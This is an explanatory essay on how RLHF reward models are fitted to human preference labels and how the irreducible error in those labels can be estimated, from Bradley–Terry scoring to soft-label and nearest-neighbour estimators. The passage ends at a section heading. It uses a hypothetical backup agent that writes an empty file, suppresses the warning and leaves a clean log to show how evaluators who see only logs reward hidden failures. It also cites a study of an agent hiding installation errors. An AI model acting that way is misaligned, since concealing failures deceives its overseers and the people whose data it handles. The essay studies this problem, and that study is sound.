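# Estimating the irreducible ambiguity in human feedback before trusting a reward model

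## Preference data, reward models and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for qualities that no formula captures, such as whether a story is engaging or an explanation is clear. People cannot judge every output a model produces during training, so developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to a limited set of human judgements. The reward model then scores outputs automatically, and these scores guide the training. It produces a score even where the human judgements don't settle which output is better. Researchers disagree about how much ambiguity the judgements leave, and about whether anyone can measure it before relying on the scores.

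### How choices become scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two AI outputs, from which an evaluator picks the better one. Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer describes how air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones, while the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". The evaluator picks the first.

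OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for collecting preference data for language models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A single ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a more recent open dataset from NVIDIA, evaluators' choices went through a good deal of processing before they became training labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five evaluators to judge each pair of outputs on a six-step scale, from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, with no step for a tie. They discarded any pair in which an evaluator found neither output valid. For the rest, they kept the three judgements that agreed best and averaged them, but dropped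 the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that evaluators had overlooked something. About 40,000 pairs remained. They left out of reward-model training any pair whose average rounded to zero, so the reward model is not trained on the closest calls. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook that goes with the course, adds that developers commonly reduce graded answers to a plain win or loss, and that the winner is only better than the alternative shown, so both outputs may be wrong.

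To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, gives each output y a score r(y). The log odds that an evaluator prefers A to B equal the difference between the two scores, or equivalently:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises this to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the chosen output already leads by 2, the loss for that pair is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the scores in its favour. When seven evaluators in ten prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A leads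 by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which gives a predicted probability of exactly 70%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Some authors also multiply the difference by a constant β, which sets how sharply choices follow value. When β is high, even a small difference in value gives nearly unanimous choices.

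The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive it from evaluators who each choose deterministically but whose personal biases affect how they judge the two outputs. They note that randomness in the comparison itself leads to the same formula. In practice, researchers tend to use the simpler interpretation, stated explicitly in *RewardUQ* (2026), that one fixed reward underlies the labels and each label is a random draw with probabilities that depend on that reward.

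In best-of-N sampling, developers generate N outputs and keep the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, they fine-tune the model on its own top-scoring outputs. In reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely while penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the starting model. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model this way, and its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

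According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams repeat the cycle, updating the preference data and the reward model as they go. Reward models are also reused across projects. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, takes its rewards from a public reward model and collects no new human labels, so old judgements can influence a model whose outputs the original evaluators never saw.

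### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out of its training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy in the usual way, as the share of those pairs in which the chosen output gets the higher score, counting ties as half. This measures agreement with the held-out labels, not with the target, which is what the evaluator would choose with full information and enough thought. If an evaluator prefers a confident medical answer but would reverse that choice after checking the dosage, a reward model that correctly predicts the label gets the target wrong.

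In a fairly demanding version of the test, Ouyang and colleagues split their evaluators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the evaluators they were trained on, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people. But most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the evaluators had to infer what those customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could misread what users intended, and predicting a misreading shared by all five groups would still count as success.

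Wang and colleagues seem to have encountered a mild case of the gap. They told evaluators to consider comments and style as well as correctness when judging code. A reward model trained only on the resulting pairs scored 54.8% on the coding questions of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts and guessing gives 50%. They suspect the instructions caused the low score. If they are right, testing the model on more labels from the same evaluators would not have exposed the problem, because those labels would also have depended partly on style.

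A reward model's accuracy also only loosely predicts the quality of the trained policy, and Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8*. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a widely used benchmark for reward models, concludes that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used another reward model as a stand-in for the target and found that accuracy on that benchmark correlated negatively with how much the trained policies improved.

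### What labels can settle

A hard label is one evaluator's choice, such as Ana picking the first poem. A soft label is the probability η that an evaluator makes that choice. If 70% of evaluators would pick the first poem, η is 0.7. Most preference datasets contain one or a few hard labels per pair, so they don't show η directly.

The Bayes error, written Err*, is the lowest error rate that any predictor of the labels can reach. For the two poems, the best predictor always answers "the first" and is wrong about 30% of hard labels. Over a whole dataset:

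Err* = average of min(η, 1 − η)

A dataset with equal numbers of pairs at η = 0.5, 0.7 and 1 has a Bayes error of (0.5 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or about 27%, so no reward model could be expected to exceed 73% accuracy on fresh labels from it. An accuracy of 72% would be close to the best possible on this dataset but poor on one where evaluators hardly ever disagree.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices identify the difference between two scores but not their absolute levels. Partial observation means that the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did or caused. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a ChatGPT user who rates an answer without seeing the web pages the system used.

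### A coin flip and a clean log

Suppose two summaries of an article are identical except that one uses "large" and the other uses "big". Evaluators read both in full, have no preference, and pick at random, so η is 0.5 and the Bayes error for the pair is 50%, the highest possible. Label uncertainty is how much the labels for the same pair vary, whatever the cause. It does no harm in this case because the summaries are equally good, so a policy loses nothing by writing either one.

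Now suppose an agent has the job of backing up a database every night, and evaluators read only its log. Sometimes the backup works. Sometimes the agent writes an empty file, suppresses the warning and leaves a log that looks just as clean. Sometimes it fails and reports the failure. Evaluators believe that nine clean logs in ten mean a working backup, and they choose by expected value. Two different targets fit their choices:

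| What happened | What the evaluator sees | Value under target 1 | Value under target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backup | Clean log | 10 | 9 |
| Empty file, unreported | Clean log | 0 | 9 |
| Failure, reported | Error message | 2 | 2 |

A clean log has an expected value of 9 under both targets (for target 1, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0). That is 7 more than an error message, so with β set to 1 the Bradley–Terry model predicts that about 999 evaluators in 1,000 will choose the clean log. The Bayes error is below 0.1%, and anyone who judged the data by agreement would think it very good. Yet after a failure, the agent should report it under target 1 (2 against 0) and hide it under target 2 (9 against 2). This is target ambiguity, the range of targets that would all produce exactly the same feedback. Lang and colleagues make a similar point with an agent that hides error messages while installing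 software.

One quantity can therefore be high while the other is low. Label uncertainty is at its maximum for the summaries, even though nothing is at stake in the choice, and almost zero for the backup logs, even though the decisive question is still unanswered.

### Which data would help

Some of a reward model's error comes from having too few pairs. Sun and colleagues point out that evaluators usually compare any given output only once. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate from outputs with similar features, and early in a project it will often extrapolate badly. Collecting more pairs of the same kind shrinks this error.

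The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a coin flip to illustrate irreducible uncertainty, since no further data or context allows a better forecast of heads than 50%. Preference labels are seldom so completely random. Suppose equal numbers of British and American evaluators compared two summaries that differed in spelling, "colour" against "color", and each group favoured its own. The labels would split evenly, but a developer who recorded each evaluator's nationality could predict nearly all of them. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, observes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that would remain after collecting more examples with the same features. The Bayes error therefore depends on both the labels and the information available to the predictor.

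The backup logs need a different kind of data, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows why with a small example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from one place, where labels are fair coin flips whatever the bit is. At a second place, the label equals the bit. A million observations at the first place don't help predict the label at the second, but a single observation at the second reveals the bit. Hiring a thousand more people to read logs is like sampling at the first place, while showing evaluators the backup files and asking them to compare a silent failure with a reported one is like sampling at the second.

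Real feedback is rarely divided this cleanly, since a few evaluators may open the file. According to Young, if only a tiny share of the data is informative, collecting more eventually resolves the ambiguity, but the amount needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. With one informative label in 100,000, a dataset of a few thousand labels would barely reduce the ambiguity. Ambiguity is therefore irreducible only with respect to a stated way of collecting feedback. In the backup example, the ambiguity that is irreducible when people compare logs may disappear when they compare files.

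### Three views of the problem

One view treats disagreement as noise around a single answer, and holds that we can estimate the minimum error this noise imposes on any predictor. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, argue that disagreement mixes several causes, since an even split can come from evaluators who waver, from two camps with firm and opposite preferences, or from evaluators who see a tie but have to choose. Lang and colleagues argue that the main problem is what evaluators cannot see, which can leave the target undetermined even when labels are plentiful and consistent.

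These views differ on three questions. The first is whether disagreement rises where evaluators lack information. If so, an estimate of the noise floor also serves as a warning about hidden failures, though it would have given no warning in the backup example. The second is whether developers can model the evaluator, including the evaluator's beliefs about the unseen part, well enough to recover the target from choices made on partial evidence. The nine-in-ten belief about clean logs was an assumption, and somebody would have to measure it. The third is whether the remaining ambiguity changes what a trained policy does. It makes no important difference when the choice is between "large" and "big", but after a failed backup it determines whether the owner of the database finds out.

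## The view that disagreement is noise with a floor that can be estimated

People who treat disagreement as noise think a developer can easily find out how much of a reward model's error is avoidable. If several evaluators label each pair, the developer can calculate the best achievable accuracy from their labels without training a model. A reward model far below that ceiling has room to improve, but once it reaches the ceiling, more training on the same kind of label would waste money. If a reward model scores above the ceiling, the developer should check whether test labels leaked into the training data, because no predictor can beat the ceiling on fresh labels in the long run.

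### From soft labels to a floor

The Bayes error averages min(η, 1 − η) because the best predictor gives whichever answer is less often wrong for each pair. Mixing the two answers at random only yields an error rate somewhere between η and 1 − η. With E standing for the average over all the pairs a developer might draw:

Err* = E[min(η, 1 − η)]

Statisticians have known this identity for decades. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, turned it into an estimator by averaging over the n items in a dataset:

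estimate = (1/n) × [min(η₁, 1 − η₁) + … + min(ηₙ, 1 − ηₙ)]

If the soft labels are exact, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is also within √(log(2/δ)/(8n)) of the true value, where n is the number of pairs. At 95% confidence, that margin is 2.1 percentage points for 1,000 pairs and 0.7 for 10,000.

The formula doesn't use the prompts or outputs, so the length of the outputs doesn't matter. Ishida and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses doctors' stated confidence to estimate how hard its diagnoses are, without storing any patient data. In their simulations, the estimator got close to the true Bayes error with far fewer examples than a neural network needed to bring its test error close to it.

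### Too few votes make the floor look too low

Nobody observes η directly, so developers estimate it with the share of m evaluators who chose the first output. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that this estimate is unbiased and that its variance falls as 1/m. But when developers take the smaller of the two outputs' shares, sampling error biases the result in one direction.

Suppose three people label a pair that is a true coin flip. A quarter of the time they all agree, and the pair contributes 0 to the estimate. Otherwise they split two to one, and it contributes 1/3. The expected contribution is 0.25, half the true value of 0.5. Five people bring it up to 0.3125. A single label always contributes 0, whatever η is. The bias is much smaller where most evaluators lean the same way:

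| Soft label η | True floor | Expected estimate, 3 labels | 5 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.254 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.3125 | 0.444 |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, worked out how fast the bias shrinks. They proved that the expected estimate is never too high, and that for an item with soft label η it is too low by at most the smaller of these two quantities:

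η(1 − η) / (m × |2η − 1|)  and  √(π/(2m))

The first quantity shrinks like 1/m and is small when η is near 0 or 1. At η = 0.9 and m = 5, it is 0.0225. As η approaches 0.5, the first quantity grows without limit, so the second sets the bound, and it shrinks only like 1/√m. Collecting ten times as many labels therefore cuts the bound by a factor of ten for a clear-cut pair but only by about three for an evenly split one.

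The result gives a much tighter bound on the bias for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Ushio and colleagues reduced its ten categories to two, animals and everything else, and used about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 test images. Their bound requires a cap on the Bayes error, and they used the 0.05% error rate of a Vision Transformer, a strong image classifier. With that cap, the bias cannot exceed 0.00276, whereas they calculate the earlier bound from Ishida and colleagues as 0.557. The earlier bound as originally printed comes to about 0.415, which is hardly more useful. The cap is a little doubtful because the classifier's error rate was measured on a different and cleaner set of labels.

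The new bound is too loose to be useful for a typical preference dataset. With three labels per pair and a Bayes error that might be as high as 27%, it allows a bias of 0.72, which is more than the largest possible Bayes error, 0.5.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much the estimated floor can depend on the estimator. GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled with emotions, has about 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, plain averaging put the floor at 25.8%, while an estimator designed for small samples put it at 39.1%. A public classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, so it could still avoid 13 errors in every 100 texts if the first figure is right, but could not improve if the second is. Inoshita concluded only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was irreducible.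 Another correction in the study estimates from the whole dataset how often annotators disagree about a text, and uses this to adjust the few votes on each one. On the simpler question of whether a given emotion is present, it raised the estimated floor from 2.7% to 3.7%.

### What an agreement rate implies

The rate at which two evaluators agree puts bounds on the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, but doesn't equal it. Many projects publish only the agreement rate, and readers tend to mistake it for that maximum.

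Two independent evaluators disagree about a pair with probability 2η(1 − η), since either one may pick the first output while the other picks the second. With e = min(η, 1 − η), this probability equals 2e(1 − e), and its average over pairs is the disagreement rate D.

Because e is at most 0.5, 2(1 − e) is at least 1, so e never exceeds 2e(1 − e). Averaging gives Err* ≤ D. For the other side, the curve 2e(1 − e) bends downwards, so its average is at most its value at the average e. Hence D ≤ 2Err*(1 − Err*), and solving for Err* gives the full result:

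(1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2 ≤ Err* ≤ D

If two evaluators agree on 73% of pairs, D is 0.27 and Err* lies between 0.161 and 0.27, so the accuracy ceiling is between 73% and about 84%. The ceiling is 84% if evaluators split 84 to 16 on every pair, and 73% if they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. Nearest-neighbour estimators, which need only one label per item, rely on the same inequality.

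This also shows that the three-label estimate of the floor is too low. With three votes, every pair of responses that isn't unanimous contributes 1/3 to the estimated floor and 2/3 to the disagreement rate, because two of the three pairings of evaluators disagree. The estimate is therefore always exactly half the disagreement rate. At 73% agreement it gives a floor of 13.5% and a ceiling of 86.5%, which is higher than any ceiling compatible with that agreement rate. For a developer with three independent labels per pair, the inequality is more reliable than the estimator.

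A model can match people's labels better than they match each other's, because two people both contribute noise, while a good model always gives the more popular answer. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who each assigned items to classes at random, using the same probabilities for each item. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of the resulting labels. On 100 new items, the annotators matched each other with an F1 score (a common accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.58, while the classifier matched them with 0.67. Because the annotators used the same probabilities, they could equally have been one person labelling everything twice, so a person's consistency with themselves isn't the ceiling either. In further simulations, the classifier lost its advantage when it lacked enough of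 the information that the annotators used.

Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that did better than human agreement, and describe a possible consequence of the mistake. Researchers collected new annotations for SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, partly because models had reached the agreement rate on older tests, which may still have had room for improvement.

### One vote or the majority

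The ceiling on accuracy depends on whether each label comes from one evaluator or a majority vote. Suppose η is 0.7 on every pair. A predictor that always picks the more popular output will match a single new evaluator 70% of the time, but it will match the majority of five new evaluators about 84% of the time. As the number of voters grows, its accuracy approaches 100%, even though individual evaluators disagree as much as before. An accuracy of 80% would therefore be suspicious if measured against single labels, because it exceeds their 70% ceiling, but not if measured against majority votes of five.

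Filtering also changes the ceiling. The dataset in the previous section with equal numbers of pairs at η = 0.5, 0.7 and 1 has a ceiling of about 73%, and dropping the pairs at η = 0.5 raises it to 85%. *DualEval* (2026), a system for ranking language models, checked a proprietary reward model only on pairs with a clear human winner. The model's accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 87.5% across domains. Someone who compared the highest figure, for mathematics, with a ceiling estimated from unfiltered pairs could easily wrongly suspect a leak. That figure also rests on only 120 pairs, so chance alone could move it by several points.

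Majority labels are attractive when the correct answer matters more than the next person's opinion. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against aggregated human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the unseen truth, so a model might be better than its score suggests. That can only work if annotators' mistakes largely cancel out, which doesn't happen when annotators misread an item in the same way.

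### When a classifier beats the floor

Ishida and colleagues first applied their estimator to real images using CIFAR-10H, which provides about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The Vision Transformer's error looked "too good to be true" because it was lower than the estimated floor in all four of the ways they divided the images into two classes.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the classifier had in effect memorised the test set, which contains near-copies of training images. Replacing those copies raised its error slightly, and a new test set raised it more, but the error stayed below the estimated floor. They eventually attributed the low error to a difference between two sets of labels. CIFAR-10's makers found images by searching the web for words such as "frog", shrank them, and had people remove the mistakes, so the labels largely reflect the original, sharp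 pictures. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the blurry 32-by-32-pixel versions and disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues tested the classifier on labels drawn from CIFAR-10H, its error rose to the estimated floor or slightly above it.

They then collected fresh labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and tested a classifier on labels from the same annotators. This time the classifier's error was 3.85%, which is above the estimated floor of 3.48%, as expected.

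The warning on CIFAR-10 therefore reflected a real problem, even though nobody had cheated. Inoshita's general rule is that when a classifier beats the floor by more than the margin of error, the cause may be leaked test labels, an underestimated floor or a mismatch between labels, and the result is not evidence of superhuman performance. Inoshita also uses separate annotators to estimate the floor and to score the classifier, because otherwise the floor would be fitted to chance variation in the votes used for scoring.

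### Repairing distorted soft labels

Ushio and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the floor from systematically distorted soft labels, like those CIFAR-10H gives for blurry images. Their setting also covers doctors' stated confidence and probabilities from language models. Each item has a distorted soft label and one hard label of the kind the developer cares about.

Calibration, which adjusts the soft labels until they match observed frequencies, is an obvious remedy but not a sufficient one. Among pairs with a calibrated soft label of 0.8, evaluators choose the first output 80% of the time. Ushio and colleagues show why even perfect calibration isn't enough by imagining two equally common classes that never overlap, so that the true Bayes error is 0. Giving every item a soft label of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half the items belong to each class, but the estimated floor is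 then 50%. The same mistake is easy to make with preference data. If developers randomise which output comes first, 0.5 is a calibrated soft label for every pair, even when evaluators are unanimous. In general, calibrated soft labels that lump unlike pairs together make the floor look too high, while small numbers of votes make it look too low.

Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which uses only the order of the distorted soft labels. Here is how it works on six preference pairs, where a hard label of 1 means that the evaluator chose the first output:

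| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted soft label | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Hard label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibrated soft label | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm sorts the pairs by soft label and uses their hard labels as starting values. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. Pairs 2 and 3 have hard labels 1 and 0, so each becomes 0.5. Pair 4 has hard label 0, which is lower than 0.5, so the algorithm averages all three hard labels and each pair becomes 1/3. The algorithm then stops because no value is higher than the one after it. No other non-decreasing sequence is closer to the hard labels in squared error.

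The last step is to put the calibrated values into the original estimator, which gives a floor of 1/6, or about 17%, compared with 40% from the distorted soft labels. Six pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate. In a large dataset, each merged block would contain many hard labels, and their average would approach the true share of evaluators who choose the first output.

Ushio and colleagues proved that this estimate converges to the true Bayes error if the distorted soft labels rank the pairs in the same order as their true η. The main part of the estimation error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many pairs. In simulations where they deliberately scrambled the order, the estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true value when fewer than about 2.5% of all possible pairings of items were in the wrong order, and they got worse as the scrambling increased.

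*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), a later paper by the same team, extends the approach to measures suited to rare classes, such as harmful outputs among mostly harmless ones. In its simulations, estimates from uncalibrated soft labels were off by about ten times the width of the confidence interval, while estimates from calibrated labels were close to the true values.

### Do preference labels come in the right order?

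Three votes per pair give a poor ordering. If 60% of evaluators prefer the first output in one pair and 70% do in another, three votes on each will put the two pairs in the wrong order 24% of the time and leave them tied 32% of the time. Ushio and colleagues got good results from isotonic calibration with few labels per item, but that was in a simulation with a true floor of only about 8%, where most items were clear-cut.

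When evaluators are divided, calibration tends to overestimate the floor. Suppose they split 70 to 30 on every pair, with the more popular output equally often first and second. Three people vote, and a fourth supplies the hard label for calibration. The best prediction from the three votes alone is that the fourth person will side with the majority, and it is wrong 39% of the time. On a large dataset, isotonic calibration would estimate the floor at about 39% and plain averaging of the three votes would give 21%, while the true floor is 30%. A developer with four labels per pair could use both methods to bracket the floor, though not very tightly.

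Graded judgements might give a finer ordering than bare votes, since "much better" ought to mean a clearer case than "slightly better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset with a six-step scale. It held out one evaluator at a time and kept only cases where all the others preferred the same output. The held-out evaluator agreed with the others more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak, but by only 3.65 percentage points. This small difference probably understates how informative preference strength is, because keeping only unanimous cases removes many of the divided pairs that a strength scale might help to identify.

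### Sentence pairs and conference papers

Ushio and colleagues also tried their method on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each of about 4,600 language-reasoning items, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The true floor for these items is unknown, so they used FeeBee, a test that adds known amounts of label noise and penalises an estimator that fails to track them. The choice of calibration method matters a good deal. On the three parts of the dataset, isotonic calibration scored between 0.0012 and 0.0029, where lower is better, while beta calibration, which assumes that the distortion follows a curve of a particular shape, scored between 0.0038 and 0.054. Beta calibration also did poorly in simulations, even when the distortion had that shape.

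Peer review is closer to preference data because people are judging quality. Ishida and colleagues averaged reviewers' scores for papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, giving confident reviewers more weight. They used the final decisions to convert these averages into probabilities of acceptance, assuming that the chair in effect accepts each paper at random with the probability its scores imply. The estimated Bayes error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. Ushio and colleagues later assembled 32,829 papers from 2017 to 2025 and applied isotonic calibration.

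They go too far in describing the result as the probability that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. The hard labels are the chairs' decisions, so the estimate concerns how well anyone could predict those decisions. If chairs always rejected good papers on some unfashionable topic, decisions would become easier to predict and the estimated floor would fall. The estimate also uses only average scores, so someone who read the reviews might predict some borderline decisions correctly.

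### Which assumptions preference data meet

The estimators assume that the labels on each pair are drawn independently from one population of evaluators, and that the distribution of those labels is the one the developer cares about.

Some public preference datasets include repeated labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) built soft labels from several of them, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. But the published labels may no longer be independent draws, depending on how the developers processed them. Wang and colleagues kept the three HelpSteer3 judgements that agreed best, which is reasonable for training, but estimating the floor requires the raw judgements. Suppose five people each simply pick one of two responses, and each response is equally likely to be picked. At least three people must agree, so keeping the three most similar choices makes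 every such pair look unanimous, and the estimated floor is 0.

Independence can fail across pairs as well. In the InstructGPT data, one person's ranking of nine outputs produced 36 comparisons, so a careless ranking can make many of them wrong at once. 36,000 comparisons of this kind therefore contain much less information than 36,000 separate judgements, and the margins of error given earlier would be too narrow.

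Treating evaluators as a single population is also a simplification. In the earlier example of British and American spelling, a reward model given each evaluator's nationality would legitimately exceed the estimated ceiling on accuracy. Developers can fix this by estimating a separate floor for each group, if they know which groups matter and have enough labels from each.

The assumption about the label distribution is the hardest to satisfy. Inoshita stresses that a floor holds only for a particular group of annotators, set of instructions and view of the item, and in CIFAR-10H, shrinking the images was enough to change it. Developers want the floor for the target label distribution, but their preference labels may come from hurried or poorly informed people. Isotonic calibration could in principle correct for this, because the hard labels used for calibration can come from a better source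 than the soft labels. A developer could collect quick votes on every pair and pay experts to examine a random sample thoroughly. The method would then estimate the floor for the experts' judgements, if the quick votes put the pairs in the same order as the experts would.

That condition fails when the quick voters lack important information. Evaluators who see only the backup agent's log almost unanimously prefer a silent failure to a reported one, but experts who open the empty file might prefer the reported failure just as strongly. The quick votes would then produce nearly the same soft label for a working backup and an empty file, and no method that relies on the order of those labels could tell the two apart.

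## Estimating the floor without repeated labels, and testing the estimators

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, and treating single labels as soft labels always gives a floor of zero. A developer who can't pay for more labels can use the prompts and outputs to find similar pairs. Similar pairs should have similar soft labels, so the label on one can serve as an approximate second label for another.

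### Neighbours as second opinions

Cover and Hart turned this idea into a bound in 1967. For each preference pair, find the most similar pair in the dataset and predict the same label. As the dataset grows, the nearest neighbour becomes more and more similar, until its soft label η is practically the same. The two labels then behave like those of two independent evaluators judging one pair, so the error rate R of nearest-neighbour prediction can replace the disagreement rate in the inequality given earlier:

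(1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2 ≤ Err* ≤ R

If nearest-neighbour prediction is wrong on 32% of pairs, 1 − 2R is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the Bayes error is at least (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.20.

The theorem, as given in lecture notes from Ohio State University, assumes that η varies continuously with the input. Devroye (1981) proved it without this assumption in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, but the lower bound still assumes unlimited data. Suppose evaluators are unanimous on every pair, but one nearest neighbour in ten has the opposite label because the dataset is sparse. R is then 0.1, which gives a lower bound of 5.3% even though the true floor is zero. The upper bound is safer because R is the error rate of an actual predictor.

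Devroye, in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, proved a similar bound for the case where several neighbours vote. If evaluators split 80 to 20 on every pair, a single neighbour puts the floor between 20% and 32%. Five voting neighbours are wrong 23.5% of the time, and the formula used by Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, then puts the floor between 16.2% and 23.5%, which is a tighter upper bound but a looser lower bound.

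### Trees and flows

Divergence-based estimators measure how much two classes overlap. In preference data, one class contains the pairs where the evaluator chose the first output and the other contains the rest. The GHP estimator links all the data points in a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links between points of different classes. Few of these links mean little overlap and a low Bayes error. Renggli and colleagues note that this is much like checking each point against its nearest neighbour.

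Theisen and Wang (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, used a generative model instead. They fitted a normalizing flow, which turns draws from simple Gaussian distributions into realistic data through an invertible function. An invertible function loses no information, so the Bayes error of the generated data equals that of the Gaussians, which they could calculate. They concluded that the best classifiers of the time were very close to optimal on some tasks but not on others. The calculation is exact for data generated by the flow, but its accuracy for the original dataset depends on how well the flow fits that dataset.

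### What an embedding leaves out

All these methods need text in numerical form, usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. An embedding can lose information about the label but can't add any. Suppose two medical answers differ only in recommending 5 mg or 50 mg of a drug, and evaluators always prefer the correct dose. If both answers have the same embedding, the pair looks identical in either order, but half the pairs will have one label and half the other, depending on which answer came first. Even with unlimited data, the estimators would put the floor for these pairs at 50%, when it is zero.

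A developer therefore can't tell from the estimate alone whether evaluators are divided or the embedding is poor. Text has to be embedded, and Renggli and colleagues found that even for images, every estimator needed a suitable transformation of the raw pixels. A lossy embedding can only raise the true floor, so a developer can try several embeddings and keep the lowest estimate. In Renggli and colleagues' experiments, choosing the lowest estimate worked well for the one-neighbour method and GHP, but could be a poor way to tune the other estimators.

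### Testing an estimator by adding noise

Renggli and colleagues designed FeeBee, the test mentioned earlier for datasets whose true floor is unknown. They replace a random share ρ of the labels with random ones, which for two classes changes the floor as follows:

new floor = Err* + ρ × (0.5 − Err*)

A floor of 0.20 rises to 0.32 when ρ is 0.4, and to 0.5 when every label is random. The original floor is unknown but must lie between zero and the error rate of the best existing classifier, so the formula gives a band of possible floors for each ρ. FeeBee penalises an estimator when its estimates fall outside this band, with a score of 0 for a perfect result and 1 for random guessing.

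Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on three image datasets and three text datasets. Nearest-neighbour methods gave the best lower bounds, but did much worse on text than on most of the images. The one-neighbour method scored 0.05 on CIFAR-10 photographs, where lower is better, but 0.25 on IMDB film reviews and 0.32 on SST2 film reviews. Most of the penalty came from estimates that were too high, and Renggli and colleagues expect better embeddings to reduce it. An ordinary trained classifier can give better upper bounds. On Yelp reviews, logistic regression scored 0.10 and the one-neighbour method 0.38. By the same reasoning, a good reward model's error on fresh labels is a natural upper bound on the floor for preference data.

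FeeBee is a weak test when the best classifier makes many errors, because the band is then wide. On Yelp, where the lowest known error rate was 27.8%, one nearest-neighbour method scored a perfect 0.00 even though its estimates clearly did not track the added noise. Preference data would probably have the same problem, because the InstructGPT reward models mispredicted 27.6% of choices by the evaluators whose labels they were trained on, which would make the band almost as wide.

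### Testing an estimator against a known floor

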